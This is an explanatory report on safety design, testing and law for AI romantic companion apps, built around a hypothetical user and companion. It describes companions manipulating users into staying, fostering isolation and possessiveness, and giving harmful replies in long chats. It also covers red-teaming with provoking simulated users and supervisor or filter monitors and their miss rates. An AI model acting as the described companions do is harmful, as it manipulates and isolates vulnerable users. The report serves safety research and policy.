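Memory provides most of the continuity in Daniel's relationship and creates much of the privacy risk. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes Relic, a system that controls what a companion called Gumi can remember and when she can send messages. Verì, an independent researcher, designed Relic to store personal details only in words the user has confirmed.

If Daniel said he was dreading a review at work, the companion would first respond to the worry and then, if it seemed appropriate, ask whether to remember the phrase and bring it up later. By default she would follow up once and then drop the subject. Each memory also has an expiry date. Daniel could pause a subject, ask her to forget it, or correct her wording. In Verì's example, the companion calls someone "accelerated", the person answers "not accelerated, just happy", and she may then use only that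 version.

Daniel would get fewer pleasant surprises, because Mara couldn't recall something he had mentioned in passing months ago. Too many requests for confirmation would also make talking to her feel like filling in a form. But users already do some of this work themselves. Namvarpour and colleagues found people maintaining biographies for their companions, correcting forgotten details and copying out their chat histories.

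Relic is still a research prototype, and some parts of the running system don't yet go through its controls. Two adults, one of them Verì, used Gumi for about a month. The pilot didn't deliberately test confirming, correcting or forgetting memories, so it provides no evidence that users would find these features helpful or that deletion works throughout the system.

Intimacy can also make it feel safe to reveal too much. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) proposes that the companion itself explain how the app stores information and remind users of the risks of oversharing. Mara could do this when Daniel first tells her something sensitive about his sister, who never agreed to let the app store information about her.

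### Crisis response

Daniel might want Mara to forget that he once felt hopeless, but a record of it could help the app recognise danger later. Relic therefore keeps safety warnings separate from the companion's memories. A warning about possible dependence goes to a human reviewer. The companion receives only instructions, such as to slow down, send fewer messages or avoid suggesting that the user should feel guilty for being away, so she can't raise the warning in an argument.

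The drawback is that the company would hold assessments of Daniel that he can't see or challenge. At a minimum, it should tell him before he signs up that it makes these assessments and that staff may read them. Relic would also need adapting for Mara, because it treats romantic pressure as a risk rather than part of the product.

When Daniel writes at 2 a.m. that he can't see the point of going on, the app should stop any role-play and sales offers. Mara could then ask plainly whether he is thinking about suicide, give him a crisis line and help him contact someone he trusts. Daniel might accept this help more easily in her familiar voice. Handing his message to a specialised model, as Chai says it does, might be more reliable, but he might feel abandoned. A company could compare the two approaches before launch.

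Verì set up Gumi to alert both the researcher and an emergency contact chosen by the participant. No emergency occurred, so the pilot didn't test these alerts. According to Verì, a larger study would need an independently reviewed plan with local services, staffing and a fallback if an alert failed to send. The companion should also never imply that help is coming when nobody has been contacted.

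Gumi's pilot would have suspended her automatically at a sign of dependence, which would be a poor model for Mara. After what happened at Replika, suddenly removing a companion from someone who depends on it looks dangerous. Sending fewer notifications and talking with the user about other support would be a gentler first step.

### Notifications, payment and goodbyes

Before sending a scheduled message, Relic checks whether the user has paused the subject, whether it is late at night and whether the companion has already followed up. It can return "NO_REPLY", in which case no message goes out. The only outside participant in the pilot answered three of 14 check-in prompts. One person's responses are limited evidence, but Mara should probably stay silent unless Daniel has asked her to follow up.

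Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group, a dating company, tried to draw people back or sell them subscriptions by sending notifications that suggested someone was interested in them. The company is now under a permanent Federal Trade Commission order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A chatbot notification such as "Mara has something to tell you" could exploit users' hopes in much the same way.

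The payment model affects every other choice. If Daniel buys messages one at a time, the company earns more when he can't stop. With a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power but adds no revenue. A subscription still gives the company a reason to make cancelling painful, so the cancellation screen shouldn't show Mara looking sad or include a message from her. When Daniel says goodnight, she should say goodnight without manipulating him into staying. The wellbeing app Flourish avoided such manipulation in the farewell tests.

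### Leaving, data export and shutdown

Human relationships can end in many ways, but a companion app could continue for as long as someone pays. Knox and colleagues suggest building in natural endings. One model is a version of the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet, that finds a partner and leaves after its owner has raised it successfully. Companions could also gradually become more independent.

If the company ends a user's relationship with a romantic companion, it could feel like being left by a partner. It would also override an adult who wants to continue. A better default would let Daniel end the relationship, take a break or make Mara less romantic, with a calm farewell if he wants one. He should be able to download his conversations and delete everything without explaining himself to Mara first.

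Knox and colleagues also recommend publishing a shutdown plan at launch. It could include insurance to keep the service running for a time, a promise to release the code, or an agreement for another organisation to take over. A company should make these arrangements while it still has money. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it said the platform would close unless someone made a workable bid. Exporting his data would preserve Daniel's history but might not recreate Mara, since another model could respond differently to the same memories. He might also take the data to an app with weaker safeguards.

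### What already exists

| Design choice | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Age check by an outside company | In products, as an option | Character.AI, Jupi AI |
| Training penalty for toxic replies | In a product | Chai |
| Training penalty for encouraging isolation | Proposal | – |
| Active support for contact with family | In a product for older people | ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps with video calls and messages |
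| Memory in words the user has confirmed | Partly built prototype | Relic |
| Separate model for crisis messages | In a product | Chai |
| Farewells without manipulation | In a product | Flourish |
| One layer enforcing all the rules | Proposal | Companion harness |
| Shutdown plan published at launch | Proposal | Knox and colleagues |

Some of the entries for products rely on what companies have said about themselves.

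### What should be ready before release

The company should start with a written list of foreseeable harms. Each entry can follow the structure used by Knox and colleagues, with a test and a response added. The entry for possessiveness might list the training target, romantic fiction in the training data and user-written personas as causes, and isolation as the harm. The cancelled dinner would be one of the tests, and if the chatbot failed, the company would train it again.

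The tests need to cover whole relationships. A simulated Daniel could talk to Mara over 60 sessions and mention cancelling on his sister in the first, thirtieth and last. Other simulated users could refuse sex, try to leave, or become suicidal after weeks of ordinary conversation. The company should also test for coldness, because a companion could pass every other test and still be too cold for anyone to want. eSafety advises red-teaming throughout development and updating models after each review. It considers testing every model best practice but recognises that some companies lack the staff or money.

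Before seeing any test results, the company should decide which ones would block the launch. For the gravest failures, such as encouraging suicide, it might allow none. But a chatbot that fails in none of *n* independent test conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 conversations without a failure, that maximum is 1%, so if 10,000 real users brought up the same problem, as many as 100 could get a dangerous reply. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the maximum would drop to 0.1%, provided that the simulated users resembled real ones.

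Even a company as small as Nomi can set safety limits that a model must meet before launch. Nomi reported holding back models that failed its self-harm tests. The tests also need checking. In one of Verì's automated tests, the apparent failure rate fell from 87% to 30% after he fixed a scoring program that had counted differences in punctuation as failures. A scoring error that counted failures as passes could let a dangerous model through.

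One named person should have the authority to stop a release, and their pay shouldn't depend on user growth. Dividing responsibility for safety can leave gaps. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and handled its safety. The partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies. Knox and colleagues would also consider safety when choosing the company's legal form and its measures of success, since these shape the product before anyone designs a feature.

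Finally, the company would need a plan for releasing and changing Mara. Because attachment develops slowly, it could release her to a small group first and watch for signs of harm, such as users withdrawing from friends. Each new model should pass the original tests before it replaces the old one. Daniel should get notice of any change to Mara's character and keep their shared history. The company would also have to decide in advance which dangers are serious enough to justify changing her without notice.

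### Whether simulated love is itself the hazard

A company could follow all of this and still face the objection that it shouldn't sell simulated love. Knox and colleagues cite several researchers who question whether anyone should develop AI companions. They also point out that the qualities that make a companion effective, such as its ability to evoke compassion, can make it harmful, and good design may not remove this problem.

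Removing jealousy and neediness might strengthen one form of this objection. An improved Mara would be patient, affectionate and always available, and users would not have to give anything in return. Knox and colleagues suggest that such a companion could make human relationships seem inferior or needlessly difficult. Constant friendliness might also leave people less able to tolerate disagreement. This matters particularly at Daniel's age. Chen and Hiniker cite research linking romantic relationships in early adulthood with later wellbeing, though people who are already doing well may also find it easier to form relationships.

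The company's power is a further concern. Fraser and colleagues argue that a business that controls intimacy on a large scale can also use it to control people. Mara might never manipulate Daniel, but a new owner could quickly change her instructions.

However, Fraser and colleagues don't conclude that attachment to a chatbot is a sickness. Users generally know that the companion is artificial, they often have human relationships as well, and loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use. People have long formed strong bonds through letters and telephone calls. An adult who understands what Mara is can reasonably decide that the comfort or erotic play is worth having, and that choice deserves weight even if someone else would find the relationship sad.

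Too much caution can also do harm. Verì warns that safety rules can turn a companion into a generic chatbot. If Mara interrupted every tender exchange with a warning, Daniel might stop confiding in her or move to an app with fewer protections. A user who describes a painful memory and gets a policy notice in reply could legitimately complain about the product's safety as well as its charm.

Autonomy is a stronger argument for allowing romance than for allowing every feature that might come with it. A user who consents to a romance with an AI hasn't thereby agreed to a companion that ignores their refusals or makes them feel guilty for seeing family. A company can remove those features and keep the romance. It is still unclear whether the remaining relationship would displace human ones, because the longest randomised trials of attachment to chatbots lasted four weeks and had no romantic persona.

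For a better test, researchers could randomly assign adults who want a romantic companion to the redesigned Mara, a conventional version or a waiting list. They could follow participants for six months or more, measuring loneliness, time with other people and how easily they stopped using the app. If people with the redesigned Mara saw less of their friends than people on the waiting list, the case against simulated love would be much stronger. If they didn't, some critics would still object that love should involve someone who can love you back, which a trial can't settle.

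## How well built-in safeguards work when tested

Many of the measures proposed for Mara are still only designs. Researchers have tested filters and detectors, mostly on invented conversations, and a few trials have tested simpler measures, such as a label saying that the chatbot is an AI. These results are relevant to the criticism that safety comes too late, because the delay matters less if a filter added years after launch protects users just as well.

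### A test made of invented relationships

Researchers in Xi'an and Shanghai released *CompanionSafe* in October 2026, which combines a safety test for companion chatbots with a filter that learns from the failures the test exposes.

The test covers 13 categories of harm. Some, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, could come from any chatbot. Others, including manipulation, control and infidelity, concern the companion's relationship with the user. The researchers used a language model to divide the categories into 135 specific behaviours, such as denying a user's accurate memories until the user doubts their own judgement, and then checked each behaviour by hand.

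The researchers created simulated users by combining traits such as age, distress and number of close friends, and removing contradictory combinations such as a married schoolchild. They drew 100 profiles for each of 13 categories and gave each profile a matching companion character and a two-sentence scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to provoke a particular failure. The model being tested played the companion and received only the character description and the conversation so far.

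A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether the failure had occurred. On a sample of 390 conversations, its verdicts scored 0.95 for agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. MIRROR-Eval did not check its judge against human labels.

The researchers tested ten models at four conversation lengths. On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe when the companion replied once and 28.1% when it replied seven times. Of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, only 16% were unsafe from the first reply. The models' average unsafe rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. Even Luna failed 27% of the tests for infidelity. Some users might not mind that failure much, so the average is a poor guide to how serious a model's failures are.

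The percentages also depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a smaller comparison, 18.7% of conversations were unsafe when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, compared with 5.1% when GPT-4o mini did. The researchers chose the model that provoked the most failures, which makes sense for finding weaknesses but means the percentages don't measure how often real users encounter them.

### A filter trained on the failures

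To train their filter, CompanionGuard, the researchers found the first harmful reply in each unsafe conversation. They labelled the conversation up to and including that reply as unsafe, and the conversation up to the previous reply as safe, so the filter had to learn what changed between the two. This method reduced the share of safe examples wrongly flagged from 46%, in a version trained on whole conversations, to 27% in the final version.

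The researchers started from Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose filter made by Meta, and trained it on 16,846 examples. The training took about half an hour on eight powerful chips, so even a company as small as Nomi could probably afford it once the examples existed.

They tested the filter on another 857 examples, 528 unsafe and 329 safe. The table compares it with general-purpose filters and chatbots instructed to apply the same definitions of harm. Most of the percentages are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall).

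| System | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% |
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard | 30% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16% | 3% |

CompanionGuard struck the best balance between catching unsafe replies and allowing safe ones, but it still missed a quarter of the unsafe ones. Luna caught nearly all the unsafe replies, but it also flagged most of the safe ones, which would make a companion almost unusable. The general-purpose filters missed most of the harmful replies, so a company that says it filters every reply with one may offer little protection against a manipulative companion.

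The false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Every safe example came from a conversation designed to provoke a failure, and ended one reply before the failure. Small talk about work should be easier to classify. The labels are also debatable. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned them as the judge, when it had the whole conversation and a specific failure to look for. When it acted as a filter, without that help, it matched its own labels only 72% of the time.

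But CompanionGuard caught less harm in real conversations. On CompanionHarm, a collection of 1,391 real companion chats, its scores imply that it caught 32% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the safe ones. On 2,123 Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit, it caught between 42% and 54% of the harmful ones. It was also much better at recognising control, where a companion gives orders or makes threats, than manipulation or disregard for the user's feelings. A company relying on it would therefore be least protected against some of the subtler harms that are distinctive to companion apps.

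### SHIELD, a supervisor that needs no training

A simpler approach is to have an ordinary language model supervise the companion. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, wrote instructions for such a supervisor, called SHIELD. It reads each exchange and issues a warning if it detects any of five kinds of harm:

- emotional over-attachment, such as a companion claiming to be irreplaceable
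- violations of consent or of the boundary between AI and human
- role-play of abuse, coercion or crime
- manipulation to prolong a conversation
- encouragement of social isolation

The researchers used several language models to generate 100 test prompts, 18 for each kind of harm and 10 technical questions as controls. Five chatbots answered the prompts, producing 498 usable conversations, each with one message and one reply. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the replies, or 12.9%, to be concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of these and missed 26, or 5.2% of all conversations. It also flagged 22 of 433 appropriate replies, a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but these made up more than a third of its 60 alerts.

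The wording of the instructions made a large difference. A version that only named the five categories left 9% of replies concerning but raised about half as many false alarms. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's filter, caught none of the concerning replies.

SHIELD's false-alarm rate is not comparable with CompanionGuard's 27%, because SHIELD's test included much easier examples, such as the technical questions. The test conversations were also too short to show whether SHIELD could detect a companion gradually drawing someone away from friends. The fall from 12.9% to 5.2% counts every flagged reply as a harm prevented, but SHIELD responds to a harmful reply with a warning, so the benefit depends on whether the user heeds it.

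### Detecting overreliance in real chats

CompanionGuard and SHIELD screen for harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues instead built detectors for signs of overreliance in users' messages, and tested them on chats people had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They ran three open models on their own machines to avoid sending intimate conversations to an outside company.

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector set-up met the study's standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70. The detectors scored 0.96 on users treating the AI as the only one who could meet their needs and 0.93 on users deferring to it on emotional questions. No set-up detected compulsive returns to the app or statements about no longer needing other people. These are among the most worrying signs on the list, but they appeared only six times in the whole collection.

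These scores are optimistic for a live app. Nguyen and colleagues reported the best of many set-ups for each behaviour. They also gave the models up to five messages that came after the one being judged, which an app wouldn't have yet. Each test set contained one positive example for every four negatives, while most of these behaviours are far rarer in real chats. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of precision in real use.

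Emotional dependence shows how much the ratio of positive to negative examples matters. It appeared in 178 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.4%, and the best detector for it had an F1 score of 0.78. If precision and recall were both 0.78 in the test, only about 17% of the detector's alerts would be correct at the natural rate of 1.4%.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The problem is worse for suicide risk, which is rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. People often misquote this figure. For example, heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the post, applied it to weekly conversations instead of users. OpenAI's separate figure for messages is 0.05%, which also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without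 a plan.

Suppose a companion app has 1,000,000 weekly users and the same share of them, 1,500 people, show these signs. Its detector has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95% of those people, and 99% specificity, so it correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged. These accuracy figures don't describe any real product.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
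| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |

Only about one alert in eight is right. In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Specificity would have to reach about 99.86% for half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity. The share of correct alerts also depends on how many users are at risk. If a companion app attracted more people in distress and 1% of its users were at risk, about half the alerts would be right even at 99% specificity.

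When a detector checks each message separately, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of messages. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

Whether one correct alert in eight is good enough depends on how the app responds. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it would be a minor annoyance, but sending the police to their homes could do serious harm. Human review is expensive, since checking 11,410 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 48 full-time reviewers, more than the 37 safety staff Character.AI reported for a far larger app.

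The chatbot can do some of this checking by asking the user. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a scoring guide that counts at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts as best practice when there are signs of risk. If Mara asks Daniel whether he is thinking about suicide and he isn't, he has only had to answer one awkward question. He might not answer truthfully, though, so a "no" shouldn't switch off every other protection.

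### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

Lawmakers have favoured reminders that the user is talking to an AI, but two large trials suggest that these reminders change very little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot, their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends.

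Stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong. People who saw these banners trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they remained about as convinced that they were right and felt just as understood and cared for. This is discouraging for SHIELD, which relies on warnings, although a warning about one specific reply might work better than a banner that never changes.

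*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found much the same in political conversations with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 with one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added no new information. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions and persuasive aim cut the shift to 6.3 points.

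Daniel also knows that Mara is an AI. A notice that she has been instructed to keep him talking might affect him more, but that extrapolates from politics to romance. Neither trial involved a companion app or anyone already attached to the chatbot.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue these reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. Their paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, and they accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026).

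### Prompts to take a break

California requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks, and ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions. No trial appears to have tested these reminders in a companion app. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists alternatives that designers could adapt from other kinds of software, including a message after 20 minutes with the option to exit or continue, and a screen that gradually fades so that people have time to finish.

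The evidence about stopping altogether is better. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to stop, and that group became less lonely and socialised more. Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, this experiment varied use itself. But being paid to stop is very different from seeing a prompt that can be dismissed with one tap. The participants also gave up general-purpose assistants rather than an AI romantic partner.

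The companion may also undermine a break prompt, for example by replying that it has one more thing to say when a user follows the prompt and says goodnight. A company could measure the prompts' effect at little expense by showing them to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups on how long they stay, how late they chat and whether they return immediately after leaving.

### Parental controls

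Parental controls can fail without anyone noticing. Common Sense Media's testers got no alerts from ChatGPT for Teens on more than a dozen accounts. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, Fowler (2026) reports that even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder produced no alert.

If the testers' accounts were typical, the true alert rate in such conversations is unlikely to be above about one in five. OpenAI may have set a high threshold to avoid frightening parents needlessly, since any detector of rare events can produce many false alarms. But parents who have linked an account may assume that no alert means all is well, so a control that rarely works could be worse than none.

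Even an alert that works reaches only parents who have set up the controls, and a teenager can avoid it by opening a second account or using another app. An alert can also put a child at risk if the parent is part of the problem. This is a particular concern for gay and bisexual teenagers, who used companion apps far more than straight teenagers in the Australian survey and may not have told their families about their sexuality.

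### Age checks and their privacy cost

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. In testing, the system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). This reported figure predates the launch of the adult mode and did not come from an independent audit.

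TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had also mistakenly put some adults in teen mode. These adults can verify their age to remove the restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

If an app with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults mistook 12% of the minors for adults, 12,000 minors would get the adult version. If it also mistook 5% of adults for minors (an invented figure), 45,000 adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. A stricter system would protect more children but require more adults to hand over documents.

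Handing over documents carries its own risk. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) describes OpenAI's use of Yoti, an outside company that can ask for a photo or an identity card. OpenAI said it deleted the data immediately after the check. Smaller companies may have less reason to be careful. Character.AI's policy allowed it to share users' data with vendors, affiliates and advertising partners, without naming them. A year later the company was bankrupt and was transferring assets to a buyer, including adults' chat histories. If a company stores proof of identity with sexual conversations, a leak could reveal who had them and do those people serious harm.

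### Safeguards in the model and around it

A company can train a safeguard into the model or put a filter around it, and the two fail in different ways. OpenAI acknowledged problems with both in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later, because parts of its safety training could weaken in a long conversation. The classifiers around the model had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity.

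OpenAI then retrained the model. In its October post, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. Clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure such improvements.

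A company can now repeat this kind of test fairly cheaply for each new model. Bentley and colleagues compared an automated judge with clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. The judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). But the clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were, and the study tested only general-purpose chatbots.

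Filters are practical for companion apps because a company can add one to a model it rents, use the same one for thousands of characters, and update it without changing their personalities. Training, unlike a filter, can make the model write a better reply. Using both is safer than relying on either alone. If a model gave harmful replies in 10% of difficult conversations and a filter caught 74% of them, harmful replies would get through in 2.6% of those conversations. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the harmful replies that remain after training may be the subtle ones that filters also miss.

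This evidence weakens the claim that safety has to come first. SHIELD reduced harmful replies from five models that its designers had not helped build, and OpenAI's retraining came almost three years after ChatGPT launched. A company that launched without good safeguards can still make its product considerably safer. But because these measures cost little, it is harder to excuse a company for launching without them.

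A filter added after launch can't undo earlier harm, and it can't change the diary, the sales offers or the notifications that bring Daniel back. It also doesn't change the model's training. If training made Mara possessive because possessive replies kept people talking, the model will keep producing them, and a filter that works as well as CompanionGuard did in its own test would miss about a quarter. Blocking the rest would change the character Daniel knows and cause some of the distress that followed Replika's update. And if the filter blocks a dangerous reply at 2 a.m., Daniel still needs an answer, so someone must have prepared one beforehand.

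## The case for requiring safeguards before launch, and the laws that do

Filters and retraining can make a companion app considerably safer after launch, so lawmakers need a reason to demand safeguards earlier. The usual case has four premises:

1. Companies can foresee some serious harms before launch.
2. Companies profit from engagement, while users and their families bear most of the harm.
3. Users can't judge an app's safety for themselves.
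4. Correcting a companion after launch costs more than designing it well.

If all four hold for a given harm, lawmakers have good reason to make companies deal with it before launch. The four hold much better for some harms than for others.

### Harms a company can foresee

The main objection to the first premise is that many harms appear only once people use an app. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), notes that even a model's developers don't know in advance how it will answer a given message.

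But a company can foresee kinds of harm without predicting exactly what Mara will tell Daniel. Some users of an app for lonely people will certainly write about suicide. Some children will enter a false birth date, and some adults will refuse sexual messages. It is much harder to foresee whether a year with Mara would leave Daniel with fewer friends, because the longest trials of attachment lasted four weeks.

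What counts as foreseeable also changes as research comes out. In 2022 a developer might not have known that "before you go, I want to say one more thing" keeps people in a chat. The farewell experiments came out in 2025, so a developer launching today has less excuse for not knowing. A law with a fixed list of harms will therefore miss those discovered later.

JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, partly because voluntary commitments largely failed with social media and a lack of public data delayed action. It also suggests reviewing the data a new law produces after one year. The comparison with social media is a good argument for early rules that lawmakers can easily revise, but it doesn't show that any particular rule will work.

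### Who profits and who pays

Fraser and colleagues compare companion apps to polluting factories. A company keeps the revenue from long conversations, while users, families and public services deal with the resulting distress and dependence. This can happen without anyone at the company intending harm.

One reply is that harmful products lose customers and attract lawsuits. But the most effective tactic in the farewell experiments didn't significantly drive customers away, and lawsuits have limits too. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety rules work better than the threat of a lawsuit when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The amount a safeguard saves a company in damages is roughly:

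saving = reduction in risk × chance of a successful claim × amount the company can pay

Suppose a safeguard costs $100,000 and cuts the risk of a $10 million harm by five percentage points. The safeguard is worth $500,000 to society. But if only one victim in five wins a claim, and the company can pay at most $1 million, the safeguard saves the company an expected 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $10,000, so a company that considered only its own finances would leave it out.

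Shavell also argued that lawsuits can be preferable because companies often understand their products' risks better than regulators do. A regulator might demand the wrong safeguard, whereas a company facing damages can choose the one that works. The argument for rules is therefore strongest for developers like Noé Campo, whose app earned about $100 a month, but regulators are least likely to notice developers that small.

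### What users can judge

Daniel can tell within minutes whether Mara is charming, but he won't learn how she handles a crisis until he is in one. Independent ratings help, though they cover few of the hundreds of companion apps and usually appear after launch.

This premise could justify requiring companies to publish their test results, a milder remedy than keeping untested products off the market. Many adults could then decide for themselves whether to use an app. Published results would do less for a 13-year-old, or for someone who chose an app while well and became suicidal months later.

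### The cost of waiting

The distress that followed Replika's update supports the fourth premise, but only for features that define a character. For a helpline notice, the reason to require it before launch is simply that people in danger go without it until it is added.

Together, the four premises most strongly support early rules on crisis response, children's exposure to sexual content, and pressure on users to stay. The case for limiting a companion's general warmth is weaker, because many adults want that warmth and it had no average effect on wellbeing in the British trial.

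### What early duties could cost

Small companies have a reasonable complaint about pre-launch rules. American Innovators Network argued that a California bill on children's companion chatbots would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Testing costs about the same however many users an app has. If testing cost $200,000, it would come to 20 cents per user for an app with a million users and $500 per user for an app with 400, about as many as Campo's has.

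Regulators could reduce the problem by providing free automated tests and asking for more thorough ones as an app grows. They would then have less reason to exempt small apps altogether, whose dangerous replies can do as much harm to the person who gets them as those from a large app.

Delaying a launch also keeps the app's benefits from users. For most users the loss is probably small, since they can choose from hundreds of existing apps and the measured benefits of companions are modest. The loss would be more serious if a rule covered only new products, because a safer app might wait months for approval while older, less safe ones stayed on sale.

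If every major update also needs approval, a company that discovers a dangerous fault may have to leave it in place while it waits. A sensible rule would let companies release urgent fixes at once and require the tests soon afterwards.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release is a middle course between launching to everyone at once and waiting for certainty. A company would start with simulated users, move to a small group of adult volunteers who know the product is unfinished, then admit more people in steps. Before each step, it would have to meet targets it had set in advance.

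A small group is useful for detecting common problems. If 5% of users began cancelling plans to stay with Mara, about 50 people in a group of 1,000 would do so. The company would need to watch the group for months and compare it with similar people on a waiting list, because some users would have cancelled anyway.

Small groups are much less useful for rare emergencies. If *p* is the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* people does so is:

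(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.15%, as OpenAI estimates, there is a 22% chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 would show such signs in a given week. The company could easily conclude that its crisis response worked when nobody had needed it. It therefore has to test that response with simulated users before letting real ones in.

Staging doesn't remove the harm of late changes either, because volunteers may become attached to a version that the company then withdraws. But the withdrawal would affect a thousand people who had agreed to a trial, instead of a million ordinary users.

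### What the laws require

No American state appears to require staged release of companion chatbots, but several require some preparation before companies can offer them. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. JCOTS counts 16 laws passed in 2026 alone, but its figure covers chatbots of every kind.

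| Law | Status | What a company must have in place | What it must do while people use the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force | Protocol for suicidal ideation and self-harm | Say that the chatbot is an AI at the start and every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Protocol for suicide and self-harm | Give minors reminders and breaks; file annual reports from July 2027 |
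| California, SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Risk assessment and safety plan | Limit minors' time; alert parents to threats of self-harm; undergo audits |
| Hawaii | In force | Crisis protocol | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; protect minors |
| Nine other states | From 2027 | Crisis protocol | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; in all but Rhode Island, protect minors |
| Australia's code | Most codes in force since March 2026 | Risk assessment; age checks or content safeguards, depending on risk | Test safeguards, handle complaints, report every year |
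| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Design that tells people they are talking to an AI | – |

The nine states are Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

The clearest duty a company must meet before launch is to have a crisis protocol. SB 243 requires an operator to prevent a chatbot "from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol" against producing suicide and self-harm content, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York asks for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such thoughts. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve states require a protocol and that most make it a condition of offering the chatbot.

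Some states require more than a crisis referral. Oregon requires "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. This covers cases where a single helpline message isn't enough. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

### Small differences in wording

Whether a law covers ChatGPT can depend on how its exclusions are worded. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, whereas California excludes those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT but that New York's may not. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid this uncertainty by covering any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", apart from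 listed exceptions.

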